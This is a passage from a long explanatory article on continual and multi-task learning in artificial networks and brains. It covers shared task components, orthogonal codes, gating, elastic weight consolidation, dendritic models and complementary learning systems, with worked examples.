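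Training used backpropagation through time, a standard method that treats each moment of a recurrent network as another layer, to minimise the squared difference between the network's output and the correct output. Penalties discouraged large weights and large activity, but nothing rewarded the network for sharing components. Limited size does not explain the sharing either, because noiseless networks nearly ten times as large also shared motifs. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks share components because the tasks are built from a common set of subtasks.

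One neuron-like property affected how the shared motifs were distributed across units, but had little to do with whether they formed. When units could not have negative activity, just as a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero pulses, each motif tended to occupy its own cluster of units. Otherwise, each motif was spread over many units.

The shared components also let networks learn a new task by changing few weights. The team trained networks on 14 tasks, froze everything, and then taught them the fifteenth (remember a direction and point the opposite way) by adjusting only the weights from its new rule cue. A network of 256 units has 256 of these weights, compared with 65,536 connections among the units. The networks learned the task quickly, and since the other weights stayed frozen, they could not forget the first 14. Training beforehand on only two tasks worked about as well, provided that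 those two contained the right motifs. Without the motif for pointing away, learning was slow and uneven. Two tasks that required the network to judge whether stimuli matched had no close relatives in the set, and networks learned them less well by adjusting only the cue weights than by full training. The method works for new tasks that recombine parts already learned, which are the easier kind.

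Other modelling studies support this. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice between goods. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, which required memory because it presented the options one after another, used a subspace nearly at right angles to the others. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi report that learning several tasks is enough for simpler networks without feedback to form representations that carry over between situations.

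### Rich and lazy learning

A network can also solve two tasks without forming a tidy code for either. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, compared two ways a network can solve a pair of tasks, using a simplified version of the tree-planting problem. The network saw a blurred blob and had to judge its horizontal position under one cue and its vertical position under the other, with the tasks alternating at random. They varied the size of each network's random initial weights.

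Large starting weights led to lazy learning, in which training barely changes the first layer. That layer's random weights already mix position and cue into many different combinations, so nearly all the learning happens in the output weights, which pick out the useful combinations. Small starting weights led to rich learning, in which the first layer learns features suited to the tasks. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster. Rich networks were more robust to noisy input and kept full accuracy when the experimenters reduced their hidden activity to three dimensions, whereas lazy networks needed eight.

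Rich networks developed the arrangement in the shape-sorting example. In each task they removed the irrelevant position and kept the relevant one, placing the two tasks on orthogonal planes. Up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one task. Through training alone, most of these units acquired weights of opposite sign from the two cues, like the +*k* and −*k* above, so one task's cue switched a unit on and the other's switched it off.

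An ablation confirmed that the network's performance depended on the gating. Removing the units that responded in both tasks did not reduce accuracy, but removing those that served a single task cut it to about 70%. That is close to what a network would score if it ignored the cue. In the shape-sorting problem, a network that added size and colour would be right whenever the two rules agreed and half the time when they didn't, or 75% overall.

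Small starting weights are not the only way to get this result. A penalty on large weights, which engineers routinely use for other reasons, also pushed a lazy network towards orthogonal codes. The later review by Flesch and colleagues suggests that pressure to save energy might have the same effect in a brain.

### Task codes in brains

The review by Flesch and colleagues cites evidence that monkeys use mostly separate neurons for some tasks. Macaques learned two unrelated schemes for classifying pictures that blended one animal into another. In the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in control, 29% of neurons were active in only one scheme and 2% in both. Flesch and colleagues conclude that brains learn to assign tasks to different sets of neurons, but the small overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the 29% divided evenly, each scheme engaged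 about 16.5% of the neurons, and two unrelated groups of that size would share about 2.7% of all the neurons by chance. The schemes clearly used mostly different neurons, but this could have happened even if learning did nothing to separate them.

The same review describes evidence for the lazy pattern. Many single neurons respond to mixtures of stimulus, rule and choice, and in one memory experiment neural activity had nearly as many dimensions as theoretically possible. Brains probably use both kinds of code, depending on the region and the task.

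Flesch, Juechems and colleagues looked for the rich pattern in people. Their 32 volunteers learned the leafiness and branchiness rules by trial and error, and a coloured frame showed which garden applied. Accuracy rose from 64% before training to 88% during scanning with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. The team calculated how similar the activity was for each pair of trees and compared the result with several candidate codes. In early visual cortex, activity mostly reflected branchiness in both gardens. In parts of the prefrontal, cingulate and parietal cortex, the orthogonal code fitted best, with the irrelevant feature compressed. People with a more orthogonal code also drew the line between good and bad trees more accurately in each garden, though the correlations were moderate (0.27 to 0.38). Because fMRI averages over many neurons, the scans show how a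 region's activity is organised overall but reveal little about individual cells.

In a reanalysis of older single-neuron recordings from two macaques, the orthogonal code best fitted the data from one animal, but a code for just one of the two stimulus features fitted the other's data better. The published figures had the colour and motion labels swapped, and Flesch and colleagues corrected them in December 2022.

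Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, provide the most direct test of whether brains reuse components as the artificial networks do. They trained two monkeys to look at an object that varied in colour and shape and to report its category by moving their eyes to one of four targets. The three tasks overlapped:

| Task | Feature to judge | Targets |
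|---|---|---|
| S1 | shape | upper left or lower right |
| C1 | colour | upper left or lower right |
| C2 | colour | upper right or lower left |

C1 combines the colour judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. A classifier, a simple program, trained to tell red from green using the activity of prefrontal neurons during C2 also worked during C1. The two tasks require different eye movements, so it must have picked up a code for colour. A classifier for eye movements trained on S1 likewise worked on C1. On C1 trials, the shared colour code appeared first and the shared movement code followed about 63 milliseconds later. The strength of the colour code on a trial predicted the later activity for the pair of targets in use, but not for the other pair. The monkeys apparently performed C1 by routing information from the shared colour subspace into the shared movement subspace.

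The evidence is limited to two animals and three tasks. The classifiers pooled neurons from different recording sessions, and the team did not disrupt the shared codes to see whether performance suffered. The team found the clearest sharing of colour in prefrontal cortex, weaker and later sharing in three other regions, and none in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

These results conflict with the 29% and 2% less than they seem to. The two animal-picture schemes divided the same images differently, so a neuron tuned to one scheme was of little use for the other. C1 and C2, by contrast, required the same judgement about colour. Both the monkeys and Driscoll's networks shared components between tasks that had something in common.

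### Finding out which task applies

Driscoll's networks received the name of the task on every trial, but the monkeys had to work out the task from which answers earned juice, and it changed without warning after each block. C2 was easy to recognise because only C2 used its pair of targets, and performance reached 85% within 15 trials. S1 and C1 were harder to tell apart, and performance on S1 rose from 47% at trial 15 to 71% at trial 75.

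To track which task the animals seemed to expect, Tafazoli and colleagues trained another classifier on prefrontal activity just before the object appeared. When C1 returned after S1 and then C2, this classifier's score for C1 rose from 42% to 54% between trials 40 and 110, where 50% is chance. Over the same trials, the shared colour code strengthened from 64% to 69%, while the shape code weakened from 53% to 49%. These changes are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if the animals were strengthening their representation of the relevant feature as they became more certain of the task.

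Even when people know both tasks, they are slower and less accurate just after switching from one to the other. Psychologists call this loss the switch cost. It may arise because the brain needs time to set itself up for the new task, or because activity from the old task lingers and competes. In 1995 Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell found that extra time to prepare reduced the cost but did not remove it, so both may play a part. The prefrontal cortex is more active on switch trials, as the tree-sorting scans confirmed, and people with damage there tend to choose the wrong task. In the scans, however, the orthogonal code fitted equally well whether or not the task had just changed. This suggests that the codes for both tasks were already in place and the extra activity had more to do with selecting between them.

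A machine does not need to copy the switch cost. The two-unit shape sorter has none, since it keeps no trace of the previous picture, and Driscoll's networks start each trial from a random state. But people also switch faster as they practice the tasks, and that may be worth copying. An ordinary network trained on alternating blocks of two unlabelled tasks does not get faster at switching.

### Fast and bounded units

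Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, built a small network that does speed up. It contains two full sets of weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, and multiplies the output of each by a single number, its gate:

y = *c*₁*W*₁x + *c*₂*W*₂x

Gradient descent adjusts the weights and the gates together. Two tasks alternate in blocks, and the network receives no signal about which one is running or when they switch. The gates resemble neural activity in three ways. They change faster than the weights, much as a neuron's firing changes faster than its synapses. One penalty keeps them from going negative, and another keeps their combined size near 1, so when one rises the other tends to fall.

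For the first few blocks, both sets of weights relearn the current task after every switch and forget the previous one, as an ordinary network would. Gradually each set specializes in one task, and from then on the gates switch between the sets when the task changes.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the correct output is (1, 0) in task A and (0, 1) in task B, and the two sets of weights have specialised, so that *W*₁ produces (1, 0) and *W*₂ produces (0, 1). During task A the gates are (1, 0). When task B begins, the error is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Gradient descent moves each gate according to the dot product of its set's output and the error, which is −1 for the first gate and +1 for the second, so the first closes and the second opens. If both sets had instead learned to produce (1, 0), the dot product would be −1 for both gates. Both would fall, and the network could reach the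 right answer only by relearning its weights.

Specialised weights therefore make the gates separate faster, and separated gates protect specialised weights, because a set behind a closed gate barely changes. Sandbrink and colleagues worked out how much specialisation survives a switch, on the assumption that the two sets are fully specialised at the start and change symmetrically. Call the specialisation *w̄*, where 1 is complete, and the difference between the gates *c̄*. Let τ be the time that gates or weights take to change:

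*w̄* = √(1 − ½ · (τ_gates / τ_weights) · (1 − *c̄*²))

Halfway through a switch, the gates are equal and *c̄* is 0. In the main simulation, the time constant τ was 0.03 for the gates and 1.3 for the weights. This gives a specialisation *w̄* of 0.994, a loss of less than 1%. If the gates were no faster than the weights, *w̄* would drop to 0.71.

Sandbrink and colleagues then tested a network with slow gates and no penalties, and it never became flexible. It overwrote its knowledge at every switch, and with further training it took longer to recover, whereas the full model got faster, as people do. In tests where the network had to combine earlier tasks into new ones, removing only the penalties still kept it from adapting quickly, so fast gates alone were not enough. Searches across many settings showed that specialisation also depended on block length, and that longer blocks helped even when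 the total training time stayed the same.

The gates did not need to be made specially fast when a task had many dimensions. The correction to a gate adds up signals from all the dimensions, while each part of the weights responds only to its own share of the error, so the gates move faster anyway. Separate gates were not essential either. In an ordinary two-layer network, units in the second layer began to act as gates when the team gave that layer a higher learning rate and similar penalties, but not without the penalties.

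The constraints come from biology, but the gradient descent that sets every weight does not. An engineer could describe the design as two learning rates and a penalty, without mentioning neurons. Most of the evidence comes from small linear networks with two or three tasks. The closest thing to a realistic test attached the gates to an image network that already recognised handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy, then alternated between the usual labels and a scrambled set. With the gates, the network soon began to recover its accuracy quickly after each switch, while the ordinary version had to keep relearning.

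Whether task selection needs anything from biology therefore depends on how the tasks arrive. When the examples are shuffled and a cue marks each one, ordinary training is enough to produce orthogonal codes and shared components, at least in networks with small starting weights or a penalty on large ones. A cue without shuffling is not enough. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a plain network that received a task cue throughout and learned both tree-sorting rules when the tasks were mixed. When it learned one garden and then the other, it treated the first garden as if it were the second. General models mostly avoid this problem because their makers shuffle the training data and their users supply the cue as an instruction. An animal, or a robot that has to learn as it goes, gets its tasks in long unlabelled stretches, so constraints like those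 on the gates look more useful there.

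## Protecting earlier learning in the connections

A network that trains on one task at a time, in long stretches, has to retain the early tasks while training keeps changing its weights. Neuroscience suggests two ways to do this. Consolidation makes the weights that an old task depends on harder to change. Context gating gives each task its own subset of units, so training on one task has little effect on the others. Both work well when the network receives a signal identifying the current task, but usually much less well without one.

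### Why a new task overwrites an old one

The two-weight network lost the size rule because the colour loss had no term for size. A large network forgets old skills for the same reason, but it has more ways to avoid this, because many settings of its weights solve task A, many solve task B, and some solve both. Training on B alone starts from the weights learned on A and usually moves them to settings that no longer solve A.

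Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reasoned that because there are so many solutions, a setting that solves both A and B probably exists near the weights that solve A. A method could find it by staying close to A's solution, provided it identified which weights could change without harming performance on A.

### Spines that last

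The method came from experiments on mice. Many of a neuron's synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on the branches (dendrites) that receive its inputs, and a spine swells as its synapse strengthens. When a mouse learns a new skill, some spines grow. They stay enlarged while the mouse learns other things, and it still has the skill months later. Other researchers then selectively erased the enlarged spines, and the mice lost that skill. The erasure result is much better evidence than the swelling alone, because it shows that the skill depended on those particular synapses.

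Flesch and colleagues describe how mice that learned to run forwards and backwards grew new spines on different branches for the two skills. Many of these spines lasted for the rest of the animals' lives.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that the brain makes important synapses less changeable. But a spine could also survive because later learning took place on other branches. Consolidation and gating both predict long-lived spines, so the mouse experiments support some kind of protection but don't show which.

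### Elastic weight consolidation

The method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues built is called elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. While the network learns task B, it minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

- L_B is the ordinary loss on task B.
- wᵢ is the current value of weight number *i*, and the sum Σ runs over all the weights.
- wᵢ* is the value that weight had when training on task A ended.
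- Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, an estimate of how much task A depends on it. The computer gets it by averaging the squares of the slopes that individual examples produce. Near the bottom of the loss it equals the curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weight moves.
- λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, with what the network learned from task A serving as the prior over the weights for task B. EWC approximates this prior with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on wᵢ* and narrower when Fᵢ is larger. The penalty is the negative logarithm of those curves.

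A network with two weights shows what the penalty does. Suppose task A's loss is 10(w₁ − 1)² + 0.1(w₂ − 1)². Training on A gives w* = (1, 1). The curvatures are 20 and 0.2, so F = (20, 0.2), and task A depends a hundred times more on w₁ than on w₂. Now let task B's loss be 0.1(w₁ + 1)² + 10(w₂ + 1)², which depends mostly on w₂. Training on B without the penalty moves the weights to (−1, −1), and A's loss rises from 0 to 40.4. With the penalty and λ = 1, the weights settle at about (0.98, −0.98). Each weight ends up close to the best value for the task that depends on it more, and both losses are about 0.40.

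Suppose instead that B depends equally on both weights, with loss (w₁ + 1)² + (w₂ + 1)². The penalty now holds w₁ at 0.82, although B's loss is lowest at w₁ = −1. A's loss is only 0.66, but B's is 3.34.

| Training on task B | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| B depends mostly on w₂, no protection | 40.4 | 0 |
| B depends mostly on w₂, EWC | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B depends mostly on w₂, equal springs on both weights | 0.19 | 4.89 |
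| B depends on both weights, no protection | 40.4 | 0 |
| B depends on both weights, EWC | 0.66 | 3.34 |

The row with equal springs uses the same average stiffness as EWC but applies it to every weight regardless of importance. This protects A slightly better but nearly prevents the network from learning B, because it holds w₂ in place unnecessarily. Protecting an earlier task interferes little with new learning when the tasks rely on different weights, but it limits new learning when they compete for the same ones. A larger λ cannot remove the competition. With λ = 10, A's loss in the competing case falls to 0.10 and B's rises to 4.92.

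In this example the penalty is an exact copy of A's loss, so EWC does as well as training on both tasks together. In a real network the penalty only approximates A's loss, because it treats each weight separately and is accurate only near w*.

### What the penalty achieved

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, which is based on a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, so the network has to learn to recognise the digits again. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier shuffles. Equal springs on all the weights protected the first task but left too little capacity for the second, as in the small example. With EWC, the network learned new shuffles and kept the old ones, and its error rate grew only modestly as the number of tasks increased.

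They also measured which weights each task relied on. When two tasks shuffled only a small square in the middle of the image, they depended on similar weights throughout the network. When the shuffle covered nearly the whole image, the early layers used different weights for each task, while the later layers still shared theirs. The later layers could share weights because shuffling the pixels doesn't change which digit the image represents. EWC therefore gives tasks separate weights only where the tasks differ.

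In a harder test, one agent learned ten Atari games in succession, returning to each several times. A score of 10 meant at least human level on every game. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned several games but did not match ten separate networks that each learned one game. Besides EWC, this agent replayed recent experience from the current game and had a few settings in each layer reserved for each game, a mild form of gating. It also worked out which game it was playing, and giving it the correct label improved the score only modestly.

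EWC's main weakness was its estimate of how important each weight was. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this estimate by adding noise to the weights of an agent that played one game. Noise confined to directions that were irrelevant according to F should have left the score unchanged, but it lowered the score as much as noise spread across all the directions that EWC leaves relatively free. EWC had therefore underestimated the importance of some weights.

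A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, supports the basic result on small networks. On shuffled and rotated digits, networks trained with EWC forgot much less than those trained the ordinary way, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

### Synapses that keep their own record

EWC needs to know when a task ends, because that is when it stores wᵢ* and calculates Fᵢ. *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* notes that most continual-learning methods need task boundaries during training, and argues that sudden changes to the loss or the network at each boundary do not seem biologically plausible.

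Synaptic intelligence (SI), which Friedemann Zenke and colleagues proposed in 2017, comes a little closer to biology. During training, an extra variable for each weight tracks how much changes to that weight have helped on the task. The original version still needs a signal when the task changes.

Metaplasticity removes that requirement. A synapse is metaplastic if its history affects how easily it changes. In 2021 Axel Laborieux and colleagues applied this idea to binarised networks, whose weights can only be +1 or −1. During training, each weight has a hidden number *h* whose sign sets the weight. Laborieux and colleagues shrank any step that would bring *h* closer to zero, and shrank it more when *h* was already far from zero. One rule of this kind multiplies the step by 1 − tanh²(*h*). The multiplier is 0.99 at *h* = 0.1 and 0.07 at *h* = 2, so once training has pushed *h* from 0.1 to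 2, the same push back towards zero moves it about 14 times less.

The rule uses no stored examples or task boundaries. Laborieux and colleagues reported accuracy approaching that of methods that use boundaries, and *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), a review, reports that metaplastic binarised networks consistently outperformed plain ones. How easily each weight changes depends only on its own hidden number. This is much more like a synapse than EWC's separate calculation at the end of every task, although the weight updates still come from backpropagation.

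### Switching units off

Context gating protects weights by keeping them out of use. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, based the idea on evidence that different tasks allow mostly separate sets of dendritic branches to respond. Their simplified version, XdG, gates whole units. It assigns each task a random subset of the hidden units and sets the output of the others to zero. A unit that outputs zero contributes nothing to the error, so training does not change its weights.

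Masse and colleagues used 100 shuffles of the MNIST digits and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, divided into 100 tasks. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* gives their scores on the shuffled digits. After 100 tasks, SI averaged about 82%, a more efficient version of EWC about 70%, and XdG alone about 61%. Combining XdG with SI raised accuracy above 90%.

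Random gating struggles alone because later tasks reuse the first task's units. Suppose each task uses a random fifth of 2,000 units. Two tasks share only about 80 of their 400 units, but over 100 tasks each unit serves about 20 of them. The chance that a unit from the first task is not reused in the next 99 is about one in four billion, so almost all of the first task's units eventually change. SI protects the most important weights on the shared units, while gating reduces the number of tasks that use each unit.

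Making the subsets smaller does not solve the problem. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applied random gating to recurrent networks that learned to reproduce the behaviour of equations, including the chaotic Lorenz system. With 90% of the units off, two tasks shared only about 1.5 units on average. The network still largely forgot the Lorenz system, and its model of the Van der Pol oscillator diverged in every run. Each task also had only about 15 units, too few to learn well. A better approach might prune inactive units after each task and reserve the remaining ones for that task. Each task would then get the units it needs rather than a fixed share, but the network would eventually run out of free units or have to reuse old ones.

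### Who names the task

XdG needs to know the current task both in training and in use, since otherwise it cannot tell which units to switch on. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, divide continual learning into three scenarios according to what the network knows when it is in use:

- **Task-incremental learning.** The network always knows which task it faces. A musician who has learned the violin and the trumpet can see which one to play.
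- **Domain-incremental learning.** Nobody names the task, but the possible answers are the same in every task. A driver who learned in sunshine and later in snow still has to steer and brake.
- **Class-incremental learning.** The network has to tell apart things it learned at different times. If it learned cats and dogs first, then cows and horses, it must now distinguish a cat from a cow.

They compared methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, which they divided into ten tasks of ten categories. Every method knew the current task during training. Accuracies are percentages:

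| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one task after another | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| SI | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| XdG | 69.9 | cannot run | cannot run |
| A separate small network per task | 76.8 | cannot run | cannot run |
| All tasks mixed together | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

EWC came within a few points of mixed training when the task was identified, but otherwise it barely improved on ordinary training, and in the class-incremental case it failed almost completely. The results were similar on an easier problem, the ten MNIST digits split into five pairs. EWC scored 99% when the pair was given, 63% when it only had to determine which of two classes a digit belonged to, and 21% when it had to identify the digit. A network that could recognize only the last two digits it learned would score about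 20%.

Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this failure occurs because protecting old weights preserves only what the old tasks required. A network may learn to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and keep both skills perfectly. It still would not have learned to distinguish a 1 from a 2, because it never saw the two together in training. Replay can provide that training by mixing old examples with new ones, and storing 100 photographs per category raised the class-incremental score on CIFAR-100 to 37.6%.

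The separate networks' results are awkward for consolidation and gating. The networks divided the same total number of weights among the tasks, so they had no extra capacity, yet they narrowly beat EWC, SI and XdG in the only scenario where all four methods can run. Ten separate networks also beat EWC on Atari. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that it is hard to achieve the sharing between tasks that ought to give a single network the advantage. XdG might have done better combined with SI, as Masse and colleagues recommend.

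Performance on shuffled digits is a poor guide to these harder cases. SI kept 82% accuracy over 100 shuffles without needing a task label, but scored only 67% on five pairs of digits in the domain-incremental scenario. Differently shuffled images probably use different weights in the early layers, so they compete little, while pairs of ordinary digits share strokes and therefore weights. Van de Ven and colleagues note that researchers now consider permuted MNIST too artificial.

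### Learning the gates from blocked practice

Masse and colleagues chose the gates at random, and many earlier models set them by hand, but brains have to learn them. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* tests one way of learning them on the two tree-planting rules, with a cue for the current garden. When a plain network learned the gardens in turn, the cue never changed within a block, so it was useless there, and nothing in ordinary training led the network to connect it to anything.

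The model adds a Hebbian step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. After each ordinary training step it changes the weights *w* from the inputs to each hidden unit by

Δw = η·y·(x − y·w)

where *x* is the input, *y* is the unit's response, and η is a step size. The first part strengthens connections from active inputs, and the second stops the weights growing without limit. Consider only the two cue inputs, shifted so that their average is zero. Garden one is then (½, −½) and garden two is (−½, ½). A hidden unit with cue weights (0.2, 0.1) responds to garden one with *y* = 0.05, so its first weight grows and its second shrinks. It responds to garden two with *y* = −0.05, and the two minus signs cancel, so the weights move the same way again. They approach about (0.7, −0.7), and the unit is then on in one garden and off in the other. A unit that starts with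 the weights reversed becomes a unit for the other garden.

The push has the same direction in both gardens, so the gates form even when the network practises one garden at a time. With the Hebbian step, the network kept the first rule at full accuracy after learning the second, and its codes for the two gardens became orthogonal, as they do in networks trained on both gardens mixed together.

In the experiment behind the model, some volunteers practised one garden in a long block and then the other, while others got the two in random order. On a mixed test without feedback, the people who had practised in blocks scored higher, although the mixed group had far more practice at switching. The difference was statistically modest (p = 0.022) and came mainly from how accurately people drew the line between good and bad trees. The mixed group tended towards a single compromise line for both gardens,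 which gives the right answer whenever the two rules agree. The model also has to explain why people differ in this way from plain networks, which do better after mixed practice.

Flesch and colleagues reproduced the human pattern by making the cue sluggish, so that part of it carries over into the next trial. If half carries over, the cue after a switch from garden two to garden one is half one and half two. Under mixed practice, the cues for the two gardens become hard to distinguish, and the network settles on the compromise line. In long blocks, the old cue has time to fade. Fifty simulated networks with both changes did better after blocked than after mixed practice, as the people had.

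The sluggish cue makes the model match people better but learn less well from mixed data, so an engineer would leave it out. The Hebbian step has more practical value, but the model still forgot more as blocks got longer, and it needed a careful balance between the two kinds of learning. The full Hebbian step worked only when the cue was the largest source of variation in the input. With real tree pictures, training was unstable until the researchers applied the step to the cue connections alone. The cue also indicated the right garden on every trial, so the model does not address situations where nobody names the task.

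Blocked practice is not always better for people, either. Flesch and colleagues cite evidence that variety helps people learn sports, foreign languages, mathematical concepts and the styles of painters. Blocking may help most when two rules have little in common and the main difficulty is keeping them apart.

### Gates on the branches

Pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, are more complicated than the units in most artificial networks. Most of their synapses lie on branches far from the cell body and have little effect one at a time. When enough inputs arrive together on one branch, that branch fires a spike, which can bring the whole cell closer to firing for up to half a second. Branches can therefore carry information about context separately from the main input. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports new evidence from voltage imaging of the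 hippocampus that branches can act independently of the cell body.

Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, most of them at the company Numenta, built artificial units on this plan. Each unit computes

y = (w·x + b) × σ(d)

where w·x + b is the usual weighted sum of the input *x* plus a constant. Each of the unit's branches multiplies a context signal by its own weights, and *d* is the strongest result, positive or negative. The function σ squeezes *d* into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the main input gives 2. In a context where *d* = 3, σ is 0.95 and the unit outputs 1.9. Where *d* = −3, σ is 0.05 and it outputs 0.1. The layer then keeps only its most active units and sets the rest to zero, an imitation of inhibition in the cortex. Training changes only the winning units and, in each of them, only the branch that responded most strongly. The gates are therefore learned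 rather than random, and related tasks can share units.

The network inferred its context from the data. For each task it stored the average of the training images, and for a new image it chose the task with the nearest average. In a stricter version nobody marked the tasks during training either, and the network started a new average when a batch of images looked unlike anything before. These are its results after 100 shuffles of MNIST, with those of the earlier methods:

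| Method | Accuracy after 100 tasks | Label in training | Label in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| XdG alone | about 61% | yes | yes |
| SI alone | about 82% | yes | no |
| XdG with SI | over 90% | yes | yes |
| Dendritic network | 81.4% | yes | no |
| Dendritic network, no labels at all | 76.9% | no | no |
| Dendritic network with SI | 91.6% | yes | no |

Chance accuracy is 10%. The experiments used somewhat different networks, so small gaps between their results mean little, but 76.9% without any labels is a good result. Removing either the branches or the sparse activity made accuracy much worse.

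Two features of the design limit what this shows. Inferring the task from the nearest average works because each shuffle gives a very different average image. In the tree-planting problem, the same tree can appear in both gardens, so the tree alone would not identify the task. The network also grows with the number of tasks, because each unit had one branch per task. Two layers of 2,048 units with 100 branches each, and one weight per pixel on every branch, come to about 320 million branch weights, more than 50 times the number of ordinary weights. Some of the protection may come from that extra capacity. Iyer and colleagues found that ordinary networks with more layers did worse, but they compared networks of equal size only for ten tasks.

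They also tested a similar network on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer and picking up an object. The tasks arrived mixed together and labeled, so the experiment tested interference between tasks rather than forgetting. The dendritic network succeeded 87.5% of the time, against 76.6% for an ordinary network that received the same label as part of its input. A larger ordinary network succeeded 73.1% of the time. The gain was biggest on the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it somewhere, where success rose from 17.3% to 47.7%. This is better evidence for gating specifically than the digit experiment is, because the ordinary network also received the task label and had more weights.

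*Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (*Neuron*, August 2026), by Sebastian Onasch and colleagues, models the biology in more detail. It simulates neurons that communicate in spikes and have several branches each. Inhibitory neurons determine which branches can change in a given context and protect the others, so one neuron can belong to several groups that store different memories, each through a different branch. This gating controls where learning happens, whereas Iyer's gates control how strongly a unit responds. According to SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from the Munich research cluster involved in the work, the simulated circuit kept its old groups while forming new ones and used sound to separate images that were ambiguous by sight alone.

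That is evidence that the mechanism could work, but experimenters have yet to confirm that brains use it this way. Some related evidence comes from mice that switched between easy and difficult tasks while researchers imaged their neurons and manipulated some of them. In NeuroCure's *Mechanism for flexible thinking and learning identified in the brain*, team leader Eduardo Maristany says that dendrites and their interaction with interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory, "lie at the core of this ability". *Local processors*, a review of dendrites and AI, adds that new spines can form in clusters and that changes confined to one branch can reduce interference between unrelated memories. Neither finding shows that inhibition selects the branch that learns.

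### At the scale of a general model

The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with modern language models. Memory is not the main obstacle to using consolidation on a large model. EWC stores two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance, and Adam, a standard training method, already stores two. Calculating importance also takes a modest amount of computation compared with pretraining.

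Identifying the task is harder. A company that fine-tunes a model on legal documents and then on medical ones knows when the task changes, so it could apply EWC. But someone who later asks the model a question does not say which round of training contained the answer, and all the answers use the same vocabulary. The model has to choose between things it learned at different times, which resembles the class-incremental scenario, where penalties on the weights failed. Engineers can prevent forgetting by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights for each new task, but, as with separate networks, something then has to pick the right set.

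These ideas have not yet solved forgetting in deployed systems. According to IT之家, the main language models were still prone to it in October 2026, almost ten years after EWC appeared. If consolidation or gating alone were enough at that scale, companies would have a strong reason to use it instead of expensive retraining.

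## Replay, sleep and spare capacity

Consolidation and gating protect an old skill by limiting how much the network can change. Replay lets every weight change but keeps training the network on the old skill while it learns the new one. Neuroscientists have a detailed theory of how the brain does this, and engineers have used replay for decades, so it is a good test case for how much of the brain's version a machine needs.

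### Fast and slow learning in the brain

In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described HM, a patient whose surgery had removed large parts of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events and had forgotten the weeks and months before the operation, but still remembered older events. In some severe cases the lost period goes back 15 years or more. Patients with this damage can still learn a skill slowly, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out to explain this pattern in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*.

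Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience performed at chance when researchers later tested their memory of it. Rats that lost it later did much better, even though they had more time to forget. Something must have changed the memory while the hippocampus was still intact. This counts against the idea that recent memories are more fragile simply because the hippocampus holds them and they fade.

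McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain has two learning systems, an idea now known as complementary learning systems theory:

1. The hippocampus stores an event quickly by changing its own synapses.
2. Later it reactivates the event's pattern in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.
3. Each reactivation changes the neocortical synapses a little.
4. After enough reactivations, the neocortex can produce the memory alone.

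Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give two reasons why the neocortex has to learn slowly. First, each experience is a single sample of the world. Suppose a synapse estimates an average by the rule *w* ← *w* + η(*x* − *w*), and the experiences *x* scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. With a step size η of 0.5, the estimate is typically wrong by about 0.58, because the latest experience makes up half of it. With η = 0.01, it is typically wrong by about 0.07. Second, the best change to any connection depends on all the others, so a network has to adjust them together over many examples.

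An animal that meets a lion at a watering hole must learn at once to avoid the place, and slow learning cannot do that. Storing the encounter through one large change to the slow network could damage what the animal knows about harmless species. The hippocampus avoids this damage by giving each event a distinct pattern of activity, even when two events are similar. But this discards what the events have in common, so a hippocampus alone would generalise badly, and it would run out of room.

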